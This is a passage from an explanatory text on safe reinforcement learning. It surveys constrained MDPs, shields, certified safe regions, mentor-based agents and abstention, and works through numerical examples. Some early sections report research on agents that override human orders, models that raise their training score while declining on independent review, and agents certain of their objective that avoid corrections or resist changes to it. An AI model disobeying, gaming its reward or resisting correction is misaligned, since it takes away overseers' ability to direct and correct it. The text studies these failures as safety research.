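Another warning sign is a robot that often calculates that disobeying is better. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, study a robot that receives an order at each step and decides whether to follow it. The robot infers the person's preferences from the orders and chooses the action that seems best. If people sometimes make mistakes and the robot's model is accurate, a robot that makes the best use of this evidence gets more reward than one that always obeys.

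The advantage of acting on its own judgement can disappear if the robot's model is missing features. In simulations, such a robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot whose model had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more often than it would have with the right model, but eventually gained the full advantage.

To detect missing features, Milli and colleagues use a robot that picks the preferences under which the person's orders are most probable. After a single order, this robot should obey if some possible set of preferences makes that order the best choice. Suppose a coffee robot knows only about sugar and assumes that more sugar always makes a drink better or always makes it worse. Given drinks with zero, one and two spoonfuls, it can explain an order for the first or the last, but not the middle one. If the middle drink is the only hot one, an order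 for it shows that the robot's model lacks temperature.

The robot can turn this into a test:

1. It obeys the first ten orders, whatever it thinks of them.
2. For each order, it calculates whether it would have obeyed if that had been the only order it had ever received.
3. If the answer is "yes" almost every time, it starts acting on its own estimate of the person's preferences.
4. If not, it assumes that its model is missing something and keeps obeying.

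In simulations with ten actions per step, this robot earned more reward than the standard version when features were missing and did equally well when none were. The test improves on measuring how noisy people's actions seem, because the robot's choices don't depend on how much human error it assumes. However, the test still assumes that people make worse choices less often. The simulated people behaved exactly that way, and each step was independent of the last, so the results don't show how well the test works with real people or longer plans.

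The test also depends on how the robot estimates preferences. A Bayes-optimal robot may disobey a first order because its prior strongly favours another action, even if no feature is missing. Milli and colleagues therefore suggest that a less-than-optimal estimator may be worth using, because its predictable behaviour makes errors in the model easier to detect.

### When two scores disagree

Many language models learn from a *reward model*, a network that designers train on people's comparisons of answers and then use to score new ones. Designers can train several reward models on the same comparisons from different random starting points. If the models score an answer at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9, they at least roughly agree. Scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.6 suggest that the comparisons didn't provide enough information to judge such an answer. The designers could then ask people to compare more answers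 of that kind.

Agreement among reward models is weaker evidence of their accuracy than it looks, because models trained on the same human comparisons can share an error. For example, if the people who made the comparisons were impressed by confident answers, every model may learn to overrate confidence.

Designers can also compare the training score with an evaluation not used in training. Suppose a model's training score rises from 60 to 70 and then 80, while independent reviewers approve 60%, 66% and then 58% of its answers. Between the second and third measurements, the model gets better at earning the score but apparently worse at what the reviewers want.

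The comparison needs enough data to distinguish a real decline from chance. If the reviewers see 100 answers each time, the standard error of the change from 66% to 58% is about seven percentage points, so the evidence is weak. With 1,000 answers each time, it is about two points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The reviewers must also be able to notice where the training score is wrong. If designers repeatedly choose whichever version the reviewers like best, the evaluation becomes part of the objective and loses some of its independence.

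### When people are wrong about the world

*Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) defines a misspecified objective as one that conflicts with how the user expects the agent to behave, rather than with what the designers want, which is the definition used so far. An expectation is a limit on how often the agent should visit certain states, such as "never enter the unsafe room". The user chooses a reward function that would lead to the expected behaviour if their beliefs about the agent and its environment were true. The reward function is misspecified if an optimal policy in the real environment violates at least one expectation.

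Mechergui and Sreedharan give an example in which an agent can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the user has mixed them up. The user therefore rewards pressing the switch they believe is safe, and the agent ends up in the unsafe state. A reward function that led the agent to the safe state would look wrong to the user. Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that a single "true" reward function may not exist for both the user's imagined world and the real one. They argue that this rules out inverse reward design, which is meant to find a reward function that works in both.

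The example shows the danger of rewarding the means instead of the end, but it doesn't show that inverse reward design fails whenever people have false beliefs. The agent can't act after reaching an end state, so in the model it can earn reward only for pressing a switch. A reward for reaching the safe state would work in both worlds, whichever switch led there. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* uses reward functions of this kind, which depend only on outcomes.

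The definition is still useful for interpreting corrections. Suppose a user stops an agent from pressing the safe switch. If the agent assumes the user understands the switches, it would conclude that the user wants the unsafe outcome. An agent that allows that the user may be wrong about them could ask which outcome the user expects. Mechergui and Sreedharan propose a similar algorithm, which infers possible expectations from the written reward function and then asks the user about them.

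### What more evidence cannot settle

Several objectives may fit everything an agent has seen. If an arrow and the exit are in the same place in every maze, no number of demonstrations in those mazes can show which one is the goal. The agent needs a demonstration in a maze where they are apart, or an answer to a direct question. But Armstrong and Mindermann's result implies that even seeing what a person would do in every situation doesn't determine what they want without some assumption about how they choose.

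An agent doesn't need to resolve the ambiguity between two objectives if the same action is best under both in every situation it will face. But it may not know which situations it will face, like the robot in the lava example.

An agent that is certain of a wrong objective expects to gain nothing by asking about it. In the score display example, asking the designers is worth 5 × (1 − p), where p is the probability the agent gives to the display being right, and p is at least 0.5. This is 1 when p is 80%, 0.005 when p is 99.9% and 0 when p is 100%. If asking a question loses 0.01, an agent that is 99.9% sure won't ask, because it expects to lose more by asking than it would gain, even though a mistake would lose the designers 5.

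Corrections don't help an agent that is certain of its objective, because it can explain each one as human error. It may even have a reason to avoid them. It would accept changes that help it pursue its current objective, but changing that objective would make the agent less likely to achieve it. Just as a dogmatic prior can stop an agent from exploring its environment, certainty about the objective can stop it from asking what people want. Designers therefore have to build in some doubt about the objective from the start, or check the objective themselves.

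## Limiting exploration with constraints and certified safe regions

Designers who know which outcomes are harmful can assign them a *cost*, separate from the reward, and set a limit on it. Whether the agent stays within that limit while learning depends on the method and on what the designers know beforehand, since no agent can avoid every trap without some prior knowledge.

### Constrained decision processes

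A *constrained Markov decision process* adds a cost c(s, a) and a limit d to the usual model. The agent's problem, as Kushwaha and colleagues define it, is to

maximise J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] subject to C(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

There can be several costs, each with its own limit.

Suppose that in the original ten-round example, a bad U also breaks a vase the first time the agent tries it. A broken vase costs 1, and the designers allow an average cost of 0.1 per game. Trying U first still gives an average reward of 6.15, compared with 5 for always taking K, but it breaks a vase in 70% of games. The best policy within the limit tries U first with probability 1/7 and otherwise always takes K. This breaks a vase in 10% of games and gives an average reward of 5.16. Kushwaha and colleagues cite a 1999 result by Altman that finite problems have at least one optimal policy that stays the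 same over time, though it may have to choose at random, as this one does.

The standard way to solve such problems is to turn the limit into a price. With one cost, the *Lagrangian* is

L(π, λ) = J(π) − λ (C(π) − d)

where the *multiplier* λ is the price of each unit of cost and can't be negative. For a fixed λ, maximising L is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r − λc. In the vase example, trying U first is worth 6.15 − 0.7λ, so the agent tries it when λ is below about 1.64 and avoids it when λ is above that.

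Designers rarely know the right price in advance. Many algorithms therefore adjust it during training:

λ ← λ + α (C(π) − d)

The price rises when the cost is over the limit and falls when it is under, but never below zero.

### Why training can break a limit that the final policy meets

Suppose λ starts at 0, α is 0.5, and the algorithm measures each policy's expected cost accurately. The first six policies all try U. Each has an expected cost of 0.7, seven times the limit, and raises λ by 0.3. When λ reaches 1.8, the agent stops trying U, and λ then falls by 0.05 per update. When λ has fallen to 1.6, the agent tries U again. From then on, one policy in seven tries U, so the average cost over each cycle equals the limit of 0.1.

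The algorithm has found the right mixture, but only by repeatedly using policies that break the limit. A high starting penalty would prevent the early violations but not the later ones, because the penalty keeps falling until the agent tries U.

Wachi, Shen and Sui, in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list 18 algorithms that learn by interacting with an environment under a limit on expected total cost. Twelve have no theoretical safety guarantee, five have a guarantee that holds only after learning has converged, and DOPE has one that also holds during training. Algorithms that learn only from existing records avoid unsafe exploration because they take no actions while learning.

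### Three kinds of limit

A limit on expected cost can allow very different risks. Suppose one robot enters a forbidden area for a single step in every run, while another enters in only 1% of runs but spends 100 steps there each time. Both average one forbidden step per run, so they meet the same limit.

| Limit | Condition | What it still allows |
|---|---|---|
| In expectation | average total cost ≤ d | severe harm in some runs, if the average is low enough |
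| With high probability | Pr(ever entering an unsafe state) ≤ δ | any amount of harm in a fraction δ of runs |
| At every step | c(sₜ, aₜ) ≤ d for every t | no step above the limit |

A limit on one quantity can sometimes enforce a limit on another. The chance of entering an unsafe state during a run is at most the expected number of unsafe steps, so keeping that number below 0.01 keeps the chance below 1%. An agent can also keep its total cost within a budget in every run by limiting each step's cost to what remains of the budget. If the budget is 10 and the agent has used 7, the next step may cost at most 3.

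Limits at every step suit dangers that a single mistake can cause, such as a torque that breaks a robot's joint. Most of the guarantees of safety during training are also for limits of this kind. Of the eight algorithms that Wachi and colleagues list for a fixed limit at every step, seven have such a guarantee. These stricter limits usually reduce reward, and the guarantees depend on what the agent knows at the start.

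### Shields

A *shield* checks each action before the agent takes it, and blocks or replaces the action if a model predicts that it could lead to an unsafe state. Wachi and colleagues connect shields with research that expresses safety rules in formal logic. Kushwaha and colleagues describe a related method from 2018 that adjusts an unsafe action until it satisfies the limits.

The model has to predict far enough ahead. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. It needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres to stop, so a shield that checks only whether the next step causes a collision will intervene too late. If the road is wet and the car can brake at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 80 metres. A shield that still uses the 40-metre figure will approve actions that make a crash unavoidable.

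The shield's model therefore has to specify which states are unsafe, how the car responds to its controls and what other road users might do. It doesn't need to include the reward. If the model is too pessimistic, the shield blocks useful actions, and the agent never finds out that they were safe unless something updates the model.

### Expanding a safe set

Another approach starts with a small *safe set*, the states and actions that the agent can certify as safe from current evidence, and enlarges it as evidence comes in. SafeOpt (2015) did this for problems like bandits, in which the agent can test any option it has certified. SafeMDP (2016) extended the idea to agents that move between states. These agents also need a safe route into and out of each new state.

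Both methods estimate safety with *Gaussian processes*, a statistical technique that predicts an unknown function and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The computing time grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as many measurements take about eight times as long. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) proposes a faster method, CoLSAFE-MDP. Its motivating example is a Mars rover with limited computing power.

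The method assumes that safety is a number g(s) that the agent can measure, with some noise, in each state it visits. A state is safe if g(s) is at least a threshold h. The *Lipschitz constant* L is the most that g can change per unit of distance. If l(s′) is a lower bound on safety at a certified state s′, the agent can certify a nearby state s when

l(s′) − L × distance(s, s′) ≥ h

Starting from states that the designers know are safe, the agent repeats these steps:

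1. It uses its measurements to calculate upper and lower bounds on safety.
2. It certifies every state that meets the condition above.
3. It leaves out states that it can't reach from the current safe set, or from which it can't return through certified states.
4. It finds the certified states next to ones that might be safe but that it hasn't certified.
5. It goes to whichever of these boundary states has the widest bounds and takes another measurement.

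If there are no such boundary states, it measures wherever in the safe set its bounds are widest. Once the bounds are narrow enough throughout the safe set, the agent starts maximising reward within it.

### A one-dimensional example

Suppose a rover starts at position 0 and moves along a line of positions one metre apart. Its safety has to stay at 0 or above, L is 1 per metre, and its measurements are exact.

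| Position measured | Safety there | Furthest certified position |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 4 |

The rover stops at position 4 because safety at position 5 could be as low as −0.6. Stopping prevents an accident if the true value is −0.3, but if it is 0.3, the rover misses a safe position and everything beyond it. The rover can't tell which is true because its measurements are the same in both cases. If the measurements could also be off by 0.5, the rover would have to subtract 0.5 from each one and would stop at position 3.

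Suppose the designers set L to 0.5, which is too low. The first measurement then certifies every position up to 5, because 2.5 − 0.5 × 5 = 0. If safety at position 5 is −0.3, the rover drives into danger even though the rule certified that position. On the way it measures 1.0 at position 3 and 0.4 at position 4. This drop of 0.6 in one metre proves that L is too low, but the certification rule doesn't check for it. If the designers set L to 3 instead, the rover can't certify position 1 and never leaves the start.

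### What CoLSAFE-MDP guarantees and needs

CoLSAFE-MDP estimates the safety of each cell in a map as a weighted average of the measurements within a distance w. It keeps two running totals per cell for this average and one more for the error bound. A new measurement changes the totals only in nearby cells, so the time per update doesn't grow with the number of past measurements.

Murali and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters an unsafe state during or after exploration. They also prove that the final policy is close to the best one within the safe region, but this guarantee can be loose. Averaging over neighbouring cells can introduce an error of up to L × w, which more measurements don't remove. With their settings of L = 0.08, w = 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the guarantee at best allows a loss of just over 16, compared with a highest possible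 return of 100 if the largest reward per step is 1.

They tested the method in simulation on a 40 × 40 map of Martian terrain, counting slopes above 29° as unsafe. They compared it with SNO-MDP, a 2020 method that uses Gaussian processes.

| Measure | CoLSAFE-MDP | SNO-MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Safety violations | 0 | 1 |
| Computing time while exploring | 0.79 s | 10.73 s |
| Computing time afterwards | 35.04 s | 75.85 s |
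| Average reward of the learned policy | 0.981 | 0.567 |

Murali and colleagues also report that their method certified nearly three times as many safe states, 1,979 compared with 674. This is doubtful because the map has only 1,600 cells, about a sixth of them unsafe. The speed advantage is more convincing, since it follows from how the method stores its measurements. However, the method needs more measurements, which on a real rover might take more time and energy than the faster computation saves.

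The safety guarantee depends on the designers knowing beforehand a safe starting set, a valid L, the size of the measurement noise, and exactly where each action leads. If the starting set contains an unsafe state, the agent may be in danger before it takes a measurement. If the designers underestimate the noise, the agent certifies states on too little evidence. If the wheels slip, the rover can end up outside the safe set even when every certificate is correct. The Mars test reused the L from an earlier test on a synthetic map, and the absence of violations doesn't show that this value was valid for the terrain.

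The method also works only for dangers that build up gradually and that the agent can measure from a safe distance. For example, the ground can get steadily steeper as a rover approaches a crater. But a wet mop one centimetre from an electrical outlet may do no harm, so an agent measuring there would get little warning.

### Falling back on a conservative policy

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy that is safe but performs poorly, which designers might get from a simulator or existing records. Its method, SOOPER, lets the agent depart from this *prior policy* as long as it can still return to it within a cost budget.

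At each step the agent adds up:

- the cost so far in this episode
- the expected future cost if it takes the proposed action and then follows the prior policy
- a penalty for uncertainty about where these actions lead

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the proposed action. Otherwise it follows the prior policy. Suppose the limit is 25, the cost so far is 12, and a shortcut would add an expected 5. With an uncertainty penalty of 9, the total is 26, so the agent stays with the prior policy. After more data has reduced the penalty to 6, the total is 23 and the agent can take the shortcut. (This leaves out discounting.)

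The agent trains in a learned model of its environment to decide which actions to propose. A simulated run ends when the safety rule would bring in the prior policy, and the agent is then credited with a cautious estimate of the reward the prior policy would earn from that point. It therefore learns to avoid triggering the rule when it can safely earn more. It also gets a bonus for going where the model is uncertain. Its proposals thus maximise a conjectured objective based on optimistic estimates of what exploration will bring, while the safety rule uses pessimistic estimates of cost.

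Wendl and colleagues prove two guarantees. With high probability, expected total cost stays within the limit in every episode, including during learning. Total regret over N episodes also grows no faster than

Γ^(7/2) × √N

where Γ measures how much there is to learn about the environment's dynamics. This is sublinear if Γ grows slowly enough, roughly more slowly than N^(1/7). Several earlier methods explored without regard to reward and guaranteed only that the final policy would be good, so the agent could perform arbitrarily badly until then.

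The safety guarantee still applies to average cost, so an individual episode can exceed the limit. The proofs also assume that the dynamics are smooth, that the true dynamics lie within the model's stated uncertainty, and that the prior policy is safe, meaning that its expected cost from any state is no higher than that of the best policy within the limit. If the prior policy doesn't meet this condition, it may not keep the agent within the limit when the agent falls back on it, and if the model understates its uncertainty, the agent may fall back too late.

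### How SOOPER performed

Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, in which the agent learned its prior policy under different physics than it faced later. They ran each task with five random seeds and estimated cost by averaging over 128 runs. SOOPER stayed within the cost limit throughout training on every task. It matched or beat the reward of every other method that also stayed within the limit.

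They also trained a real remote-controlled race car to reach a goal behind three tyres, with 60 control decisions per second. Its prior policy came from a simulator. Over five repetitions, average cost stayed within the limit throughout training, and the final policy earned about twice the prior policy's reward. The car may still have hit tyres, because the cost of a collision depended on the car's kinetic energy and a gentle touch counted for little.

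Further tests show how much the method relies on a good prior policy. In one navigation task, the researchers halved the size of the goal. An agent that started from a policy trained on the larger goal learned the new task, while agents that started from scratch did not within 200 episodes, even with a safe policy to fall back on. When the fallback was to brake, the agent stayed safe but learned more slowly.

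SOOPER also stayed within its limits when the researchers added random disturbances of up to 0.25 to actions on a scale from −1 to 1, although the proofs assume a different kind of noise. Wendl and colleagues say it can handle these disturbances as long as the prior policy is conservative enough. The guarantees also rely on resets between episodes, and the researchers leave learning from a single unbroken run to future work.

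### Learning only from safe behaviour

In *Safe-Support Q-Learning*, Lim, Jeong and Lee (2026) set the stricter aim of never visiting an unsafe state during training. A fixed *behaviour policy* collects all the data. It can be far from optimal, but it must vary its actions and stay within the safe set. Designers can build one from a hand-written controller or train one on records of safe behaviour.

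The method is a version of *Q-learning*, in which the agent learns a value Q(s, a) for each action in each state. Standard Q-learning updates this value towards

r + γ maxₐ Q(s′, a)

This is risky when the data contains only safe actions. The agent never sees what the unsafe ones do, so it may overestimate their values, and the maximum then picks out those errors. Lim and colleagues replace the update target with

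r + γτ ln Σₐ π_b(a | s′) exp(Q(s′, a) / τ)

where π_b is the behaviour policy, slightly smoothed so that no action has zero probability, and τ controls how far the agent can depart from it. The learned policy then picks each action with probability proportional to π_b(a | s) × exp(Q(s, a) / τ). If π_b chose all actions equally often, this would be the entropy-regularised learning described earlier.

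Suppose the behaviour policy π_b picks each of two safe actions 49.5% of the time, and smoothing gives an unsafe third action the remaining 1%. The safe actions have values of 1 and 2, the unsafe one has an estimated value of 2, and τ is 1. The learned policy picks the unsafe action 1.5% of the time, compared with 42% if π_b weighted all three actions equally. But the 1.5% rises to 23% if the agent overestimates the unsafe action's value at 5. Restricting data collection keeps training safe but doesn't guarantee a safe final policy.

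Lim and colleagues tested the method on two small standard problems. In FrozenLake, the agent crosses a 4 × 4 grid with holes. The hand-written behaviour policy never moved towards a hole and favoured the best route, so writing it required knowing where the holes were. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a cart, and angles above 9° counted as unsafe. With behaviour policies based on a standard controller, the method learned stably, and its pole angles were mostly smaller than those of other methods with similar returns. In the version with continuous actions, the method was too cautious and performed poorly when the agent had to estimate the behaviour policy from records.

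With this approach, the agent can only find better combinations of actions that the behaviour policy already takes. It cannot certify anything new as safe, as it could with an expanding safe set. If the behaviour policy sometimes leaves the safe set, the agent visits unsafe states during training. Lim and colleagues call their assumption "primarily conceptual" and acknowledge that in practice their method allows a small probability of such visits.

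### When the safety cost is wrong

All these methods limit the harms that the designers have specified. Wendl and colleagues argue that keeping cost separate from reward prevents an agent from earning a high reward through harmful behaviour, but this is true only of harms that the cost includes.

In the vase example, suppose the sensor that records broken vases misses half of them. Trying U then has a measured cost of 0.35, so the algorithm lets the agent try it with probability 2/7 instead of 1/7. The average measured cost per game is still 0.1, as the designers asked, but the agent breaks a vase in 20% of games. If the sensor misses every vase, the agent always tries U and breaks one in 70% of games.

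The same can happen with the safety measures in the experiments:

| Experiment | What counted as unsafe or costly | A harm this could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mars rover | steep slopes | getting stuck in loose sand on level ground |
| Race car | hitting the three tyres or leaving the arena | hitting a person who walks into the arena |
| CartPole | a pole angle above 9° | the cart hitting something beside its track |

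Even with a valid Lipschitz constant and perfect measurements, the rover could certify a patch of level sand as safe. A shield that doesn't count sand as dangerous would likewise let the rover drive onto it.

Wendl and colleagues extend their proofs to costs that the agent has to learn, by adding a margin for its uncertainty. More data reduces that margin if the measurements are right on average. But if a sensor always misses half of the broken vases, the learned cost will be wrong, and more data won't correct it. The same was true of the faulty reward sensor in the shower.

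## Limiting exploration by caution, asking for help and avoiding side effects

Cost limits and safe sets protect only against dangers that the designers can describe. An agent may avoid other dangers by asking a *mentor*, a trusted person or policy, to choose or approve an action. It can also assume the worst about anything it doesn't understand, or avoid actions that would make other goals harder to achieve.

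### Asking a mentor in the trap example

Take the version of the ten-round example in which a bad U ends all later reward, and add a mentor who knows which kind of U the agent faces. Asking uses up one round, in which the agent earns nothing. The agent then takes the better action for the other nine, so its expected total is

0.3 × 9 + 0.7 × 4.5 = 5.85

| Plan | Without the trap | With the trap |
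|---|---|---|
| Always K | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Try U first | 6.15 | 3.00 |
| Ask first | 5.85 | 5.85 |

Without the trap, trying U is better than asking because a good U already gives reward during the trial. With the trap, asking is best if enough rounds remain to use the answer. With n rounds left, asking gives 0.65 × (n − 1) and always taking K gives 0.5 × n, so asking is better only if at least five rounds remain.

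In most formal models, the mentor acts in the agent's place when asked, so the agent doesn't lose the round. A mentor who knew the truth would then raise the expected total to 6.5, the same as for an informed agent. Asking still takes up the mentor's time, and researchers count the questions separately from the reward.

### Planning for the worst credible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, describe an agent that chooses its plan as follows:

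1. It ranks the possible worlds by their posterior probability.
2. It takes the most probable ones until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β, such as 95%.
3. For each plan, it finds the lowest expected return in any of these worlds.
4. It picks the plan for which this lowest return is highest.

With β = 95%, this agent takes K in the trap example, because the worlds it considers include one where U is bad. It would try U only if it were more than 95% sure that U was good, whereas a Bayes-optimal agent would need to be only 50% sure.

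The rule also rejects harmless trials. In the original game, trying U first gives 4.5 in the worst case, while always taking K gives 5, so the agent never tries U and loses 1.15 on average. For the same reason, it would never use a round to ask for help.

Cohen and Hutter therefore add a separate rule for deferring to a mentor. At each step the agent randomly draws one possible world and one model of the mentor from its beliefs, and calculates how well that mentor would do in that world. It defers if the result exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is zero.

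Suppose the trap game goes on forever, and the agent is sure that the mentor knows what reward U gives. At each step, the agent has a 30% chance of sampling the world where U is good. In that world, the mentor would get a reward of 1 per round, 0.5 more than K gives. If the margin is drawn uniformly from 0 to 2, this advantage exceeds the margin a quarter of the time. The agent therefore defers to the mentor with a probability of 7.5% per step until it learns whether U is good.

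Cohen and Hutter prove that in the long run the agent does at least as well as the mentor, and that its probability of deferring shrinks to zero. The proof holds even if the agent can't recover from mistakes, but it assumes that the true world and the mentor's policy are among those the agent considers possible, and that true rewards never fall below some positive minimum. The agent can also do better than its mentor. If the mentor flips a fair coin to choose between an action with reward 1 and an action with reward 0.5, the agent learns to choose the first one more than half the time.

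Their safety theorem concerns any event E that has never happened, such as a particular kind of accident. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time is at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

where w is the initial probability of the true world. The constant c is the relative weight of an imaginary world that is identical until E happens and then gives no reward. This is the construction behind AIXI's dogmatic prior, used here for protection, and the evidence likewise never changes the relative weight until E happens. If β is high enough, the imaginary world stays among those the agent considers, and any action that causes E has a worst-case value of zero.

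The designers don't have to describe E or even think of it, although E must be simple enough for the agent's world models to detect. They must still choose β, and the value they need depends on w and c, which they would not know for a realistic agent. If w is 0.001 and c is 0.01, for example, β has to be at least 99.99999% to keep the risk below 1%. If the mentor first acts for long enough to raise the probability of the true world to 0.5, a β of 99.995% is enough.

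The theorem applies to both good and bad events, so an agent this cautious would avoid causing an unprecedented cure as well as an unprecedented accident. The theorem also gives no protection against E once the mentor has caused it. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that the agent is intractable except with very simple sets of worlds, and that their performance results hold only in the limit.

### Handing exploration to a mentor

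Cohen and colleagues designed an agent called Mentee in response to their theorem that agents which keep trying everything end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee leaves exploration to its mentor, and the more it expects to learn, the more likely it is to hand over control. To estimate how much it would learn, it calculates how far bursts of exploration of various lengths would change its beliefs on average, using the same measure as the information bonus in the alarm environment.

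In the ten-round example, an answer from a mentor who knows the truth gives the agent 0.88 bits of information. It would give only 0.08 bits if the agent thought U had a 1% chance of being good, and none if the agent already knew whether U was good. But the number of bits doesn't measure how useful the answer is. In the earlier variant where U yields either 0.4 or 0, the answer would still give 0.88 bits, although it couldn't change the agent's choice.

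Like the pessimistic agent, Mentee is guaranteed in the long run to perform at least as well as its mentor and to defer with a probability that shrinks to zero. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximate version in a simple environment where some mistakes were permanent and the mentor was weak. Mentee did better than both its mentor and existing agents designed to be asymptotically optimal, as the theory predicts, but one simple environment is limited evidence. Leaving exploration to the mentor also limits it to the actions the mentor takes, so an agent whose mentor always takes K learns nothing about U.

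### Delegating only when safety is in doubt

Kosoy derives rates for a setting with finitely many states, actions and hypotheses. The mentor must never take an action that leads into a trap, and in every state it must have more than an ε chance of taking an action that is best in the long run. The mentor can therefore be quite bad at the task, as long as it avoids traps.

Each of the agent's hypotheses describes both how the world works and how the mentor behaves. The agent divides time into intervals and proceeds as follows:

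1. At the start of an interval, it draws one hypothesis from its beliefs, as in Thompson sampling, and adopts the best policy under it.
2. Before each action, it checks every hypothesis it still considers possible. If the mentor would never take this action under one of them, the agent delegates the choice to the mentor.
3. It updates its beliefs using what happens, including what the mentor does.
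4. It discards any hypothesis whose probability has fallen below a threshold η.

Suppose the mentor in the trap example never takes U if it is bad, but takes it half the time if it is good. When the agent draws the hypothesis that U is good, it plans to take U. Because the mentor would never take U under the other hypothesis, the agent delegates to the mentor. If the mentor takes U, then U must be good, and the agent can take it from then on.

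If the mentor takes K four times in a row, the probability that U is good drops from 30% to 2.6%. With η = 5%, the agent then discards the hypothesis that U is good and settles on K. This keeps the agent out of the trap, but if U is good, there is a 1 in 16 chance that the mentor takes K all four times anyway and the agent misses out on reward.

The rates depend on α = 1 − γ, where 1/α is roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent. Total regret grows no faster than α^(−3/4), and the number of delegations behaves like α^(−1/4). Ignoring constants, this gives:

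| Steps that matter | Regret | Delegations |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 100 million | 1 million | 100 |

However, the worst-case bound on regret also grows with the number of hypotheses N, at least as fast as N^(3/2). With 100 hypotheses, the bound is uninformative for horizons below about a trillion steps, even if every other constant is 1.

This agent can approach the informed-optimal policy even if its mentor rarely acts well, whereas Mentee and the pessimistic agent are only guaranteed to match their mentors. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* applies delegation to an agent that must also learn the reward function from its mentor. It gives a similar long-run guarantee under a strong assumption about the mentor, and allows for states where the mentor's choices stop being informative.

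### Asking for help in unfamiliar situations

A real agent may never see the same state twice, so it needs to apply old advice to new situations. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study this problem for an agent whose only aim is to avoid catastrophe. Its payoff in each round is its chance of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the product of these payoffs is its overall chance. For example, a 99.9% chance in each of 1,000 rounds gives only a 37% chance overall. They therefore require the agent's total extra risk, compared with the mentor's, to shrink to zero as the planned number of rounds T grows, because the total can stay large even if the average risk per round shrinks.

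They assume *local generalisation*, meaning that advice from one situation works almost as well in a similar one. If the mentor says an action is safe in one state, taking it in another adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the states. For example, a 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually call for the same treatment. If the risk jumps at exactly 3 mm, the assumption holds only if the two spots count as far apart.

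With local generalisation alone, any algorithm that asks for help in a shrinking share of rounds is, in the worst case, almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor would always avoid one. The positive result also requires the mentor's policy to come from a known class that is simple enough to learn, such as all rules of the form "brake if the obstacle is closer than x metres". For some classes, including this one, the inputs must not be too concentrated around particular values.

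In the later paper that describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, Plaut and colleagues extend the result to agents that also have to earn reward and whose actions affect later states. Suppose there are two possible actions and n numbers describe each state. One version of the algorithm works like this:

1. The agent predicts the mentor's action from a weighted set of candidate policies.
2. It looks for a state within a distance ε of the present one where it asked for help because the situation was unfamiliar, and where the mentor took the action it now predicts.
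3. If there is no such state, it asks, does what the mentor does, and remembers the answer.
4. If there is one, it takes the predicted action. It also asks occasionally at random, to reduce the weight of candidates that predict the mentor wrongly.

The agent can still make wrong predictions, but it acts on one only if the mentor took the same action in a nearby state, so each adds a risk of at most L × ε. Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), and the number of wrong predictions grows roughly as T^(1/(2n+2)). Multiplying the two shows that the total extra risk shrinks as T^(−1/(2n+2)).

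They then split the agent's regret into the loss from ending up in worse states than the mentor and the loss from taking worse actions in the states it reaches. Since a mistake can affect the reward in every later round, the regret can be about T times the extra risk. Both regret and the number of questions therefore grow roughly as

T^((2n+1)/(2n+2))

which is slower than T, so the average of each per round shrinks to zero. For a million rounds, ignoring constants and logarithms, this gives:

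| Numbers describing a state | Exponent | Share of rounds with a question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 3% |
| 2 | 5/6 | 10% |
| 10 | 21/22 | 53% |

Regret here means the shortfall compared with the mentor, not with the best possible policy. The agent needs no prior knowledge of the environment and never observes its rewards, but it must know the class of policies, observe the full state and measure distances perfectly. Measuring distances perfectly amounts to detecting unfamiliar situations perfectly, which is an unsolved problem. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, and suggest that starting with existing data could greatly reduce the number of questions.

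### Abstaining when there is no mentor

Liaw and Plaut point out that it may be impractical to give every AI system a human supervisor. Their agent, which can abstain for a reward of 0 or commit to its existing policy, explores only within a limited distance of the familiar input:

1. The agent trusts inputs within a distance of ln T from the familiar input and always abstains on those further away.
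2. It divides this trusted region into small cubes with sides of length T^(−1/(n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions.
3. In each cube, it keeps the average reward from committing.
4. It commits unless that average is below zero even after adding one margin for chance and another for differences within the cube. After that, it always abstains in that cube.

Inside the trusted region, the agent optimistically keeps committing until it has evidence of harm. It has to commit to learn, because abstaining gives it no information about the reward from committing. The distance limit caps the damage from each trial. If reward changes by at most 1 per unit of distance and there are a million rounds, ln T is 13.8, so committing loses less than 14 on average even at the edge of the region.

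Liaw and Plaut prove that expected regret grows no faster than

(L + σ²) × T^((n+1)/(n+2)) × (ln T)^(n+1) + T × Pr(distance ≥ ln T)

where L is the most that reward can change per unit of distance and σ measures the noise in the rewards. The second term is the reward the agent misses by abstaining on distant inputs. For any fixed distribution of inputs, the whole bound grows more slowly than T.

The first term depends heavily on the number of dimensions. With a million rounds, the trusted region contains about 2,800 intervals in one dimension but about 600,000 squares in two, and the agent must learn about each one separately. With all constants set to 1, the first term falls below T only after about 25 million rounds in one dimension and about 10²⁰ in two. An agent may do much better than its worst-case bound, but the guarantee is useful only for problems with very few dimensions.

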